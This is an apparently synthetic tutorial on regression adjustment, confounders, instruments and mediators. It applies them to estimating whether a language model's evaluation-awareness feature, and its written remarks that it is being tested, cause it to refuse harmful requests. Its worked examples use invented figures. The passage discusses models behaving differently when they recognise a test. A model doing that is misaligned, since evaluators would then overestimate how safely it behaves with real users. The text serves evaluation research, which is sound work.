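# Regression adjustment, confounders and mediators in estimating what changes a model's behaviour

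## Effects, causal graphs and the quantity to be estimated

Regression adjustment is a statistical method for estimating how much one thing changes another without running an experiment. The analyst compares cases that differ in the supposed cause but have the same values of certain other variables, called controls, and takes the remaining difference in outcome as the estimate. Researchers developed the method to study people, such as patients, workers and voters. It applies just as well to language models, with the same problem that the estimate depends on which controls the analyst includes.

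With language models, the question of cause usually arises when an evaluator runs a model on a set of harmful requests, records its internal computations and answers, and finds that one internal feature is more active when the model refuses. The feature may cause the refusals, or certain requests may trigger both the feature and the refusals, in which case switching the feature off would leave the refusals unchanged.

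The answer matters most when the feature tracks the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) examines this case. If recognising a test makes a model refuse, its refusal rate in a safety test overstates how often it will refuse in ordinary use. If blatantly harmful requests cause both the recognition and the refusal, this overstatement is less of a concern.

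### Features, rollouts and written reasoning

A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, a long list of numbers called activations represents the token's current state. An internal feature is a direction in the space of those numbers, or one or more neurons, that tracks some property of the text or the situation.

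Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, build such a direction from sixteen pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair has wording like "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They take the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token, average it over the pairs and scale the result to length one. Projecting any other prompt's activations onto this direction gives that prompt a score. In all six models they examined, the score at the best layer separated benchmark questions from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

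Steering means adding a multiple of such a vector to the activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. A rollout is one sampled response to a prompt. In the models discussed here, it includes written reasoning (a chain of thought) before the final answer. The reasoning affects the answer because the model produces each token from all the tokens before it. Sometimes the reasoning contains a sentence such as "This appears to be a test", which is called verbalised evaluation awareness (VEA). The feature and VEA are separate variables, because the feature can be high in a rollout whose reasoning never mentions a test.

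### Two outcomes for every rollout

Let F be the evaluation-awareness feature, with F = 1 for high and F = 0 for low, and let Y = 1 when the model refuses and Y = 0 when it complies. F is the treatment, the variable whose effect is in question, and Y is the outcome. Each rollout i has two potential outcomes, Y_i(1) if the feature is set high and Y_i(0) if it is set low. The effect on that rollout is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), which equals 1 if setting the feature high turns compliance into refusal, −1 if it turns refusal into compliance, and 0 if it makes no difference.

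*Probing potential priming* explains that the outcomes are called "potential" because a researcher observes only one of the two for each individual. If a patient took the drug, for example, the researcher can't observe what would have happened without it. This is less of a problem with models, because an evaluator can run the same prompt again with the feature altered. But logged rollouts have the same limitation as patient records, because each rollout has only one value of F and one value of Y.

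What the evaluator can hope to learn from such a file is an average. The total effect of F is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all rollouts, with everything downstream of the feature left to respond, including whatever the model goes on to write. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, call the same target the average causal effect. (A direct effect, which leaves out the part that travels through some intermediate variable, is a different quantity with different controls.)

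Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, expresses the idea with an operator, do. Think of the system as a list of equations, one for each variable, that determine its value from its causes. The operation do(F = 1) deletes the equation for F, writes F = 1 in its place and leaves every other equation alone. P(Y = 1 | do(F = 1)) is the refusal rate of the altered system, and it is the same number as P(Y(1) = 1). So the total effect is

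P(Y = 1 | do(F = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(F = 0)).

The ordinary conditional probability P(Y = 1 | F = 1) is the refusal rate among rollouts in which the feature happened to be high. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, describe conditioning as narrowing attention to some of the cases, whereas intervening changes the system that produces them.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the gap. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 rollouts, half on blatant prompts, which openly ask for something clearly harmful, and half on subtle ones. Let D = 1 for a blatant prompt. Blatant prompts look like benchmark items, so they tend to raise the feature. They also cause refusals independently of the feature.

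| Prompt | Feature | Rollouts | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant (D = 1) | High | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Blatant (D = 1) | Low | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Subtle (D = 0) | High | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Subtle (D = 0) | Low | 400 | 40 | 10% |

Refusals end 310 of the 500 rollouts with a high feature (62%) and 90 of the 500 with a low feature (18%), so the conditional probabilities differ by 44 percentage points.

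If we set the feature high in all 1,000 rollouts and keep the same prompts, half blatant and half subtle, the model refuses 70% of the blatant prompts and 30% of the subtle ones, or 50% overall. If we set the feature low in all of them, the rates are 50% and 10%, or 30% overall. The total effect is 20 points, less than half of the raw difference. The other 24 points arise because 80% of the high-feature rollouts had blatant prompts, against 20% of the low-feature ones. This calculation assumes that, among prompts of the same kind, nothing else affects both the feature and refusal.

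An association can also be much weaker than the effect of an intervention would suggest. Heidari and colleagues had another model rate, from 0 to 3, how much awareness of being tested each output showed. The rank correlation between this rating and the feature's score on the prompt stayed below 0.19 in absolute value in every layer of every model. Yet steering along the same direction raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model, which nobody could have predicted from the correlation. Low variation in the ratings explains part of the contrast, since at least 93.9% of each model's unsteered outputs were rated 0. Strong steering may also push the feature to values that no prompt in the data produced.

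### Forks, chains and colliders

Getting from 44 points to 20 required the causal assumption that the prompt affects the feature and not the reverse. Causal graphs show such assumptions. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may directly affect the second. The arrows never form a loop. A path is any route between nodes along the arrows, whichever way they point, and all paths consist of three small patterns.

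| Pattern | Arrows | Are A and C associated? | And among cases with equal B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | A ← B → C | Yes | No |
| Chain | A → B → C | Yes | No |
| Collider | A → B ← C | No | Yes |

In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and violent crime, so the two rise and fall together, but among days of equal temperature, sales don't help predict crime. In a chain, the first variable affects the middle one, which affects the last. For example, a switch changes the state of a circuit, and the circuit lights a bulb. Once we know the state of the circuit, the position of the switch doesn't help predict whether the bulb is lit.

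Colliders are different, because comparing cases with the same value of the middle variable creates an association where none existed. The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (2016), by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, illustrates this with two independent coins and a bell that rings if either lands heads. Among the occasions when the bell rings, the second coin must show heads if the first shows tails, but is equally likely to show heads or tails if the first shows heads. Knowing one coin then helps to predict the other, although neither affects the other.

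In the same example, an unreliable witness reports whether the bell rang. The report is a descendant of the bell, meaning that following arrows forwards leads from the bell to the report. Suppose the witness is right nine times in ten. Among the occasions when the witness reports a ring, the second coin has a 90% chance of showing heads if the first shows tails, and a 50% chance if the first shows heads. The coins are associated, though less strongly than when conditioning on the bell itself, because conditioning on a descendant of a collider partly conditions on the collider.

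For longer paths the rule is as follows. A set S of variables blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

- the path contains a fork or a chain whose middle variable is in S;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S.

A path is closed if it is blocked at any one variable. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) gives the example X1 → X2 ← X3 → X4 → X5. Without conditioning, this path is closed because X2 is a collider. Conditioning on X2 alone opens it, and this is the only one of the eight possible sets of middle variables that does. Also conditioning on X3, the middle of a fork, or X4, the middle of a chain, closes it again.

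If S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent among cases with equal values of S, in any data that the graph could have generated. If S leaves a path open, the theorem as stated in *Quantum Causal Models* (2019) guarantees only that some set of probabilities compatible with the graph makes the two variables dependent. Two open paths can cancel exactly, leaving the variables independent, though this is usually unlikely.

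### The graph of the running example

The refusal example needs four variables. D is how blatant the prompt is, F the evaluation-awareness feature, V the presence of VEA in the written reasoning, and Y refusal. The graph has five arrows:

- D → F and D → Y, because a blatant request both looks like a test and invites refusal;
- F → V, because a model with an active feature is more likely to write that it may be in a test;
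- V → Y, because the final answer depends on the reasoning before it;
- F → Y, for every influence of the feature on refusal that does not go through such a sentence.

That last arrow covers more than one mechanism. Feng and colleagues distinguish three pathways by which changing their VEA-related neurons can alter refusal. The change can remove the sentence from the reasoning, which is the only pathway that runs through V. It can also weaken awareness that the model never puts into words, or alter what those neurons contribute to a direction that controls refusal.

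Three paths connect F to Y. Two of them, F → Y and F → V → Y, follow the arrows forwards and together carry the total effect. The third, the fork F ← D → Y, is a back-door path because it begins with an arrow into the treatment. It would produce an association between F and Y even if F had no effect. D is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome, and V is a mediator, a variable through which the treatment changes the outcome. Conditioning on D closes the back-door path, but also conditioning on V would close F → V → Y, which carries part of the effect.

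Pearl points out that a graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, since an arrow only allows for an influence, possibly a tiny one, while a missing arrow rules out a direct influence. This graph has no arrow from D to V, so blatancy can affect the written reasoning only through the feature. It also has no unrecorded common cause of F and Y, or of V and Y. Both are strong claims about a real model. An evaluator can check one consequence of the missing arrow from D to V, which is that VEA should be equally common on blatant and subtle prompts among rollouts with equal F. If the rates differ, the graph is wrong somewhere.

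Numbers for the arrows complete the example. Half the prompts are blatant, and

P(F = 1) = 0.2 + 0.6 D

P(V = 1) = 0.1 + 0.5 F

P(Y = 1) = 0.08 + 0.10 F + 0.20 V + 0.40 D.

These equations reproduce the refusal rates in the table. For a blatant prompt with a high feature, VEA has probability 0.6, so the refusal rate is 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.40 = 0.70. Pearl and colleagues show that in a linear system like this one, the total effect can be found by multiplying the coefficients along each path that runs forwards from treatment to outcome, then adding the products. F → Y contributes 0.10 and F → V → Y contributes 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, so the total effect is 0.20, which matches the 20 points found before.

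### What a regression coefficient measures

A linear regression of Y on F finds the straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Since F has only two values, the slope is just the difference between two averages, 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44. A regression of Y on F and D fits

predicted Y = 0.10 + 0.20 F + 0.40 D,

and the coefficient of F is now 0.20. Both regressions are correct as descriptions. The 0.44 is the difference in refusal between high-feature and low-feature rollouts as they come, and the 0.20 is the difference between such rollouts on the same kind of prompt.

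A comment reproduced in *Understanding regression models and regression coefficients* (2013) objects to the common statement that a coefficient gives the change in the outcome when the other variables "are held constant". It calls this an oversimplification because the regression only allows for how the other predictors actually varied in the data at hand. *Graphical Causal Models* more bluntly tells readers not to follow economists who write "the effect of X" for the coefficient of X.

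The difference shows up in the error terms. The residuals of a regression are uncorrelated with its predictors by construction, whatever the truth may be. The error in a causal equation stands for real influences on the outcome that the equation leaves out, and these may well be correlated with the treatment. Leave D out of the equation for refusal and it joins those influences. D is more common by 0.6 among high-feature rollouts than among low-feature ones, and it adds 0.40 to the refusal probability, so the slope on F becomes

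0.20 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.44.

The slope equals the total effect only if the omitted influences are uncorrelated with F after adjusting for the controls, and the controls neither absorb part of the effect nor open a path that was closed. Whether these conditions hold depends on the graph. Cinelli and colleagues consider whether to add a variable Z to the regression in each of seventeen small graphs. Adding Z removes bias in some graphs, makes no difference to bias in others, and in others biases an estimate that was correct without it.

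The data cannot determine which graph is right, because observed associations are usually compatible with many graphs, as *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* notes. Suppose that the arrow between D and F pointed the other way, so that F affected D. The table of 1,000 rollouts could be identical, but D would be a mediator, the total effect would be 0.44, and the regression that controls for D would give the wrong answer. Pearl and colleagues make the same point with a drug trial, in which the right analysis adjusts for the patients' gender but must not adjust for blood pressure measured at the end of the study. Collecting more data does not help because, as Pearl observes, conclusions remain as sensitive to causal assumptions in a large sample as in a small one.

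In the refusal example, the direction of this arrow is easy to defend. The evaluator wrote the prompt before the model computed anything, so the feature cannot have made the prompt more blatant. This argument applies when blatancy is a property of the prompt alone. If a judge instead rates blatancy from the whole rollout, including the model's reasoning, the rating could depend on what the feature led the model to write, and the arrow might run in both directions.

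## Confounders and the back-door criterion

Once an evaluator has drawn a graph, the choice of controls depends on its back-door paths. Pearl introduced a test, the back-door criterion, for whether a set of controls closes these paths without touching the effect itself. As Packt's *The back-door criterion* gives it, following Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, a set S satisfies the criterion for a given treatment and outcome if

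- no variable in S is a descendant of the treatment, and
- S blocks every path between the treatment and the outcome that contains an arrow into the treatment.

In the refusal graph, the set {D} satisfies the criterion, but {D, V} does not, because V is a descendant of F.

Satisfying the criterion is enough to remove confounding, but it isn't necessary. Cinelli and colleagues include a graph in which the treatment changes a variable that is connected to the outcome only through the treatment. Controlling for that variable breaks the criterion's rule against controlling for descendants of the treatment. It causes no bias, though it may make the estimate less precise.

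### The adjustment formula

If S satisfies the criterion, the refusal rate under an intervention is

P(Y = 1 | do(F = f)) = Σ_s P(Y = 1 | F = f, S = s) P(S = s).

The evaluator divides the rollouts into strata, groups with the same values of S, and finds the refusal rate at F = f in each. The evaluator then averages these rates, weighting each stratum by its share of all rollouts. *Statistical methods in public health*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, equates this average with direct standardisation, which epidemiologists use to compare populations with different age structures.

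Each condition of the criterion justifies one part of the formula. S contains no descendants of F, so setting the feature cannot change S, and each stratum keeps its share P(S = s). S also blocks every back-door path, so within a stratum, high-feature and low-feature rollouts differ systematically only in the feature and its consequences. The refusal rate observed at each feature level in a stratum is therefore the rate that setting the feature to that level would produce there.

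The raw conditional probability is an average of the same stratum rates with different weights:

P(Y = 1 | F = f) = Σ_s P(Y = 1 | F = f, S = s) P(S = s | F = f).

All the confounding comes from using P(S = s | F = f) where the effect requires P(S = s). The difference can be large enough to change the sign of the answer. Suppose an evaluator tests another model on 1,000 blatant prompts and 1,000 ambiguous ones, whose harmfulness is unclear, with these invented results:

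| Prompt | Feature | Rollouts | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | High | 800 | 640 | 80% |
| Blatant | Low | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Ambiguous | High | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Ambiguous | Low | 800 | 200 | 25% |

The model refuses in 680 of the 1,000 high-feature rollouts and 370 of the 1,000 low-feature rollouts, a crude difference of +31 percentage points. Within each kind of prompt, however, it refuses 5 points less often when the feature is high. The adjustment formula gives a refusal rate of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% with the feature set high and 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 25% = 55% with it set low, so the adjusted difference is −5 points.

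This is Simpson's reversal, in which the pooled association has the opposite sign to the association in every stratum. It happens here because 80% of the high-feature rollouts have blatant prompts, which the model usually refuses for other reasons. An evaluator who trusted the crude figure would expect suppressing the feature to make the model much more compliant, whereas the adjusted figure implies that it would make the model slightly less compliant.

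If the rollouts are independent, the standard error of the adjusted difference is about 2.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −9 to −1 points. The data are therefore only modest evidence that the feature lowers refusals, but very strong evidence against an effect near +31 points.

### Choosing a set on a larger graph

Real prompts differ in more than blatancy. The Helsinki slides include an exercise on a graph with several causes of treatment and outcome, and its abstract variables translate easily into the refusal example. Let B be the benchmark a prompt comes from, T its formatting template, H its topic and W the number of alarming words in it. The arrows are:

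- B → T and B → D, because benchmarks differ in their templates and in how blatant their prompts are;
- H → D and H → W, because some topics produce more blatant requests and more alarming words;
- T → F and D → F, because a standard template and a blatant request both look like a test;
- D → Y and W → Y, because blatancy and alarming words both invite refusal;
- F → V → Y, through which the feature has its effect.

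The evaluator first excludes the feature's descendants, here V and Y, from adjustment, then lists the back-door paths and checks whether each candidate set blocks them all.

| Back-door path | No controls | Control for D | Control for D and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| F ← D → Y | Open | Closed | Closed |
| F ← T ← B → D → Y | Open | Closed | Closed |
| F ← D ← H → W → Y | Open | Closed | Closed |
| F ← T ← B → D ← H → W → Y | Closed | Open | Closed |

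Every sufficient set must contain D, since D is the only variable between F and Y on the path F ← D → Y. But D is a collider on the longest path, so controlling for D alone opens that path. Also controlling for any one of T, B, H or W closes it again.

Including D and T in the regression is therefore sufficient, even though this leaves out the benchmark and the topic, which are both common causes of the feature and refusal. A useful control also does not have to be a confounder. The template affects refusal only through the feature, but controlling for it blocks a path that starts from the benchmark.

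Checking separately whether each variable is a confounder would not have led to this answer. *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (1999) reports more generally in its abstract that causal diagrams reveal shortcomings in the traditional criteria for confounding when there are several potential confounders.

The set {D, W} is sufficient too. Pearl and Paz (2014), in *Confounding Equivalence in Causal Inference*, show that any two sets satisfying the criterion have the same potential to reduce bias. The evaluator can therefore check the graph by comparing the estimate adjusted for {D, T} with the one adjusted for {D, W}. If they differ by more than sampling error, either at least one arrow is missing or wrong, or the regressions have the wrong form. Agreement is weaker evidence, because an unrecorded common cause could bias both estimates equally.

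Common causes of the treatment and a mediator are easy to overlook. Suppose some prompts contain the word "evaluation". The word may raise the feature, and the model may also repeat it in its reasoning, which creates the path F ← word → V → Y. The word then confounds the effect of the feature on refusal, even if it doesn't influence refusal directly. Cinelli and colleagues treat such variables as good controls for the same reason as ordinary confounders.

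### Omitted-variable bias

In a linear model, the bias from leaving out a confounder has a simple formula. Let the feature and blatancy now be continuous scores, and suppose that

Y = α + βF + γD + u,

where u is uncorrelated with F and D. Regressing Y on F alone gives the slope Cov(F, Y) / Var(F). Substituting the equation for Y turns this into

β + γ Cov(F, D) / Var(F) = β + γδ,

where δ is the slope from a regression of D on F. The bias γδ is the product of how strongly the omitted variable affects the outcome and how much it differs between cases with different values of the treatment. If either is zero, leaving the variable out does no harm.

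For example, let F = 0.8D + e₁ and Y = 0.3F + 0.5D + e₂, with independent errors, and let D and F each have variance 1. Then Cov(F, D) = 0.8 and δ = 0.8. The crude slope is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, more than twice the true effect. Adding D to the regression brings the slope down to 0.3.

δ and the coefficient in the equation for F are different quantities, but they are equal here because both variables have the same variance. If e₁ had variance 1, F would have variance 1.64, δ would fall to 0.8 / 1.64 = 0.49, and the crude slope would be 0.54.

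The formula also gives the exact crude difference in the table of 2,000 rollouts. At the same feature value, the refusal rate is 60 percentage points higher for blatant prompts than for ambiguous ones, so γ = 0.60. Blatant prompts make up 80% of high-feature rollouts and 20% of low-feature ones, so δ = 0.60. The crude difference is therefore −0.05 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.31. Its sign is the reverse of β's whenever γδ has the opposite sign to β and is larger in magnitude.

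An evaluator who never recorded blatancy can still use the formula to work out the sign of the bias. If blatancy raises refusals and is more common when the feature is high, the crude slope is biased upward. Sensitivity analyses extend this reasoning by calculating how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to account for the whole result.

### What regression adds to stratification

With one two-valued control, the evaluator can compute the adjusted estimate from a table. Ten such controls produce 1,024 strata, many with few or no rollouts. Regression can still produce an estimate because it assumes a shape for the relationship between the controls and the outcome, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that shape matches the real relationship.

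Suppose a judge grades prompts 0, 1 or 2 for blatancy, with equal numbers at each grade. The feature is high in 20%, 20% and 80% of rollouts at grades 0, 1 and 2. The model refuses 20%, 20% and 74% of the time, whatever the feature's value, so the feature has no effect. Yet a linear regression of refusal on the feature and the grade gives the feature a coefficient of 0.10. A straight line in the grade can't match a refusal rate that stays flat and then jumps. The feature is also high much more often at grade 2, so the regression attributes part of the misfit to the feature. Giving each grade its own indicator variable brings the coefficient to zero.

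Regression also changes the question when the effect differs between strata. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts of each kind, with these refusal rates:

| Prompt | High-feature rollouts | Low-feature rollouts | Refusal rate, high | Refusal rate, low | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 900 | 100 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Ambiguous | 500 | 500 | 54% | 20% | 34 points |

Half the prompts are blatant and half are ambiguous, so the adjustment formula gives an average effect of 17 points. A regression of refusal on F and D gives 25 because least squares weights each stratum by n p(1 − p), where n is its number of rollouts and p is the share of them with a high feature. This gives more weight to strata with a more even split, where the comparison is more precise. The weights are 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 90 for blatant prompts and 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 250 for ambiguous ones, so the estimate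 is 34 × 250 / 340 = 25 points. The evaluator can recover the 17 points by adding the product of F and D to the regression, which gives each kind of prompt its own effect, and then averaging the two effects, weighted by each kind's share of the prompts.

If the feature were high in all 1,000 blatant rollouts, the weight on blatant prompts would be zero. The regression's coefficient of 0.34 would come entirely from the ambiguous prompts, and nothing in the output would indicate a problem. The regression would also imply that the model refuses 56% of blatant prompts when the feature is low, even though the data would contain no such rollouts.

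The adjustment formula is undefined in this case because it requires a refusal rate at both values of the feature in every stratum. Statisticians call this requirement positivity, which means that P(F = f | S = s) must be above zero for every value f under comparison and every s that occurs. When it fails, the evaluator can limit the claim to ambiguous prompts, look for blatant prompts on which the feature stays low, or intervene on the feature directly.

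Positivity is a particular problem with model internals. If the evaluator reads the feature at the last token of the prompt, before the model has sampled anything, the prompt fixes the feature's value apart from small numerical differences between runs. Rollouts on the same prompt then provide no variation in the feature to learn from. The evaluator has to control for a coarser description of the prompt, such as its blatancy and topic, and assume that this description captures everything about the prompt that affects both the feature and refusal. A feature read during the written reasoning does vary between rollouts on the same prompt, but the text sampled before that point may affect both the feature and the answer.

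### When the confounder is unrecorded

A recorded variable can sometimes stand in for a missing confounder. If the evaluator no longer knows which benchmark each prompt came from, adjusting for the template still blocks the path through the benchmark. But adjusting for a judge's error-prone score for blatancy usually removes only part of the bias. In some cases, no variable on the path is available for adjustment.

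Records of how people use language models are often confounded, because users choose their model and the preferences behind that choice also affect how they rate the output. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study how to compare models from such records. In their graph, the treatment is the chosen model A. It produces an output M, which receives a score Y. The recorded context X includes the prompt. An unrecorded user state U affects both A and Y, which opens the back-door path A ← U → Y.

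The graph also has no arrow from U to M, because a model given the same context responds in the same way whoever is asking, and no direct arrow from A to Y, because the choice of model affects Y only through the text the model produces.

In an invented example, one model always writes short summaries and another always writes long ones. Half of all readers prefer brevity and score short summaries 0.9 and long ones 0.7. The other half prefer detail and score short summaries 0.3 and long ones 0.7. If 80% of the people who choose the short-summary model prefer brevity, its average logged score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, against 0.70 for the long-summary model. If every reader used both models, the short-summary model would average only 0.60 and the long-summary model would still average 0.70. The logged scores therefore rank the models in the wrong order, and collecting more of them would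 make the 0.78 estimate more precise without correcting the ranking.

Jin and Syrgkanis add two sources of data. The first is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, which removes the arrow from U to A. The second is a simulator that reruns the models on stored contexts to show what each would have written. The experiment supplies a scoring rule r*(x, m), the average score of output m in context x. The value of model a in context x is the average of r*(x, M) over the outputs M that the simulator draws from a. In the example, r* is 0.6 for a short summary and 0.7 for a long one, so a model in the experiment that wrote each kind half the time would have a value of 0.65.

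Randomisation alone removes the confounding, since each model's average score in the experiment is already an unbiased estimate of its value. Their theorem uses the experiment and the simulator together to identify these values, and the logs only to reduce estimation error afterwards. The simulator isn't needed for identification, but it makes it possible to learn more from few scores, because a score for one model's output also helps to value similar outputs from another.

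The paper also claims that identification is impossible without randomisation, however large the log. That is stronger than the graph implies. All of A's effect passes through the recorded output, and U does not affect that output, which is the situation covered by the front-door criterion, one of the two criteria in Javidian and Valtorta's *An Overview of The Back-Door and Front-Door Criteria*. Within one context, the front-door formula is

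P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_a′ P(y | m, a′) P(a′).

The back-door adjustment formula compares how users of different models score the same text, then weights each group by its share of all users. The logs contain all the quantities in this formula, but it also requires positivity, meaning that every model must produce each text at least occasionally. Two models rarely produce identical summaries of an article, so for free text, logs are still not enough in practice.

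Jin and Syrgkanis tested ways of combining logged and experimental data, using a language-model judge's scores for 20 summarisation systems on 48 news articles. They constructed the logs and experiments by resampling these stored scores, and measured regret, the loss in score from recommending a system other than the best one for an article. With 2,000 logged scores and 20 randomised ones, the estimator that used only the experiment had an average regret of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that used the logs. With 200 randomised scores, the experiment-only estimator's regret fell to 0.0121, while the other method's stayed at 0.0128. A biased estimate from plentiful data can therefore beat an unbiased one from very little, though the advantage may not last as the experiment grows.

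These gaps are small, and differences of a few thousandths may be noise. The experiment-only estimator does not use the log, yet with 20 randomised scores its regret was 0.0170 alongside the small log and 0.0140 alongside a log ten times larger. The method is also limited to single responses. In a longer conversation, the user's follow-up messages shape what the model writes, so the arrow from U to M is no longer missing.

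### Instruments

An evaluator who can't set the treatment may still be able to randomise something that influences it. The length of a model's reasoning is a good example. An instruction can ask for fifteen steps, but the number the model writes also depends on how the attempt is going. The instruction can serve as an instrument, a variable Z that meets three requirements:

- Z changes the treatment;
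- Z shares no common cause with the outcome;
- Z affects the outcome only through the treatment.

Suppose the number of steps is S = Z + U and the quality of the answer is Y = −0.2S + 0.6U + e. U is how carefully the model happens to work on an attempt, and more care leads to both more steps and better answers. Z, U and e are independent, and Z and U have variance 1. Each extra step lowers quality by 0.2. But Cov(S, Y) = −0.2 × 2 + 0.6 = 0.2 and Var(S) = 2, so regressing Y on S gives a slope of +0.1, and longer reasoning appears to improve the answer.

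The instrument recovers the right answer because Z is unrelated to U. It gives

Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, S) = −0.2 / 1 = −0.2.

With a two-valued instrument, this ratio is the difference in average outcome between the two assigned groups divided by their difference in average treatment. Using Z as an ordinary control instead would amplify the bias from U, as Cinelli and colleagues warn.

The requirement that Z affect the outcome only through the treatment is usually the hardest to defend. If Z changes the treatment by π and also changes the outcome directly by κ, the estimate is off by κ/π, so even a small direct effect produces a large error when the instrument is weak (that is, when π is small).

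*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) reports a case in which the ordinary and instrumented estimates had opposite signs. The study tests whether longer reasoning makes models worse at recognising that a question has no determinable answer. Seven models answered 45 questions under five instructions, five times each, for 7,875 responses. For 31 of the questions, such as forecasts of one-off events, the correct choice was "cannot be determined". The other 14 were controls with definite answers. The instructions asked for a direct answer, up to three steps of reasoning, about seven steps, about fifteen steps, or reasoning of any length. Every model saw every question under every instruction, so the instruction could not depend on how an attempt was going.

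Accuracy on the undeterminable questions was 77.1% with a direct answer and averaged 64.4% over the four reasoning conditions, a drop of 12.7 points. Accuracy on the controls fell by 1.7 points. The main logistic regression compares these two changes through an interaction coefficient, which is negative if reasoning does more harm on undeterminable questions. The coefficient was −0.69 with the assigned instruction as the treatment (any reasoning against none).

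Bogdan then used the number of steps that the models actually wrote:

| Treatment in the regression | Interaction coefficient | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steps written, counted by sentence | +0.42 | 0.27 to 0.56 |
| Steps written, instrumented by the assigned instruction | −0.53 | −0.86 to −0.20 |
| Steps written, counted by paragraph | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.25 |

When length is counted in sentences, longer reasoning seems to do relatively better on the undeterminable questions. The instrumented estimate has the same sign as the assigned-instruction result. Bogdan's explanation for the reversal is that a model may write a long response because it is struggling or because it is working carefully, so the number of steps reflects how the attempt was going as well as the instruction.

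This explanation is plausible, but confounding may be only part of the cause. Counting steps by paragraph also makes the coefficient negative without an instrument, so the sign depends partly on how steps are measured.

The instrument is also questionable because the instructions differ in more than length. One requires a single line with no other text, while the fifteen-step version asks the model to consider "multiple angles". Telling a model to reason step by step may also suggest that the question has an answer to find. If so, the −0.53 attributed to the number of steps includes an effect of the wording.

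The −0.69 estimate does not have this problem, because it is the total effect of the instruction through all routes, but it has other limits. When Bogdan allowed the instruction's effect to vary from question to question, the coefficient became −0.47, with an interval from −1.03 to 0.15. The effect was clearest in three Qwen models, and the smallest model, phi3.5, showed the opposite pattern. None of the seven models was trained specifically for long reasoning.

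An instrument for the evaluation-awareness feature would have the same problem with wording. An evaluator could tell the model, at random, either that it is talking to a real user or that it is talking to an AI evaluator, as in the prompt pairs that Heidari and colleagues used to build their direction. This would probably shift the feature. But the model might also refuse a real user more often because a real user could act on a harmful answer, and the instrumented estimate would include that difference in the feature's effect.

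## Mediators and controls that remove part of an effect

Adjusting for a mediator, unlike adjusting for a confounder, removes part of the treatment's effect from the estimate.

Suppose that the evaluation-awareness feature F is a continuous score which the evaluator sets at random. V measures how much VEA the written reasoning contains, Y measures how firmly the model refuses, and

V = 0.5F + e₁

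Y = 0.1F + 0.4V + e₂,

where the errors are independent and have variance 1. Raising F by one unit raises Y by 0.1 directly and by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through V. The total effect is 0.3, and a regression of Y on F alone gives 0.3.

If the evaluator adds V to the regression, the coefficient of F falls to 0.1. The regression now compares rollouts that contain the same amount of VEA, so the extra VEA that a higher F produces no longer contributes to the estimate. Statisticians call this overcontrol. If the evaluator wanted to know how much suppressing the feature would change refusals, reporting 0.1 would understate the answer by two-thirds.

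The usual signs of a good regression don't reveal this problem, because V predicts refusal well and adding it improves the fit. Controlling for a noisy measure of the mediator can also remove part of the effect. If a judge's rating equals V plus noise of variance 1, controlling for the rating gives a coefficient of 0.2, halfway between the total and the direct effect. Controlling for response length, number of reasoning steps or tone can cause the same problem, because the model produces them after the feature may already have affected its behaviour.

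### Why the direct effect needs another assumption

In this example, 0.1 is only the part of F's effect on refusal that does not go through V. The regression estimates this part correctly only if V and Y have no unrecorded common cause, and randomising F does not guarantee that.

Let U be how much the model happens to dwell on the possible harms of a request early in its reasoning. Dwelling on harm makes the model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse:

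V = 0.5F + 0.6U + e₁

Y = 0.1F + 0.4V + 0.5U + e₂.

U is independent of F and has variance 1, and e₁ now has variance 0.64, so V still has variance 1 among rollouts with equal F. The best linear prediction of U from F and V is 0.6(V − 0.5F), or 0.6V − 0.3F. Substituting this for U in the second equation gives the regression that the evaluator would obtain:

predicted Y = −0.05F + 0.7V.

The coefficient of F has the wrong sign. If two rollouts contain equal amounts of VEA but one has a higher F, that rollout probably has a lower U, since otherwise it would contain more VEA. When F is one unit higher, U is on average 0.3 lower, which lowers Y by 0.15 and more than offsets F's direct effect of 0.1. In the graph, V is a collider on the path F → V ← U → Y, so controlling for it opens the path.

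The regression without V still gives the correct total effect of 0.3. With V included, the coefficient is 0.1 − 0.5ab, where a is the effect of U on V and b is the effect of U on Y. The coefficient becomes negative when ab exceeds 0.2, which happens even if a and b are both a moderate 0.45.

To estimate a direct effect, the evaluator therefore has to deal with back-door paths from the treatment to the outcome and from the mediator to the outcome. Recording U and adding it to the regression would bring the coefficient back to 0.1. The evaluator could instead set the mediator as well as the treatment, which is often feasible with a language model because the evaluator can write part of the model's reasoning.

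### The controlled direct effect

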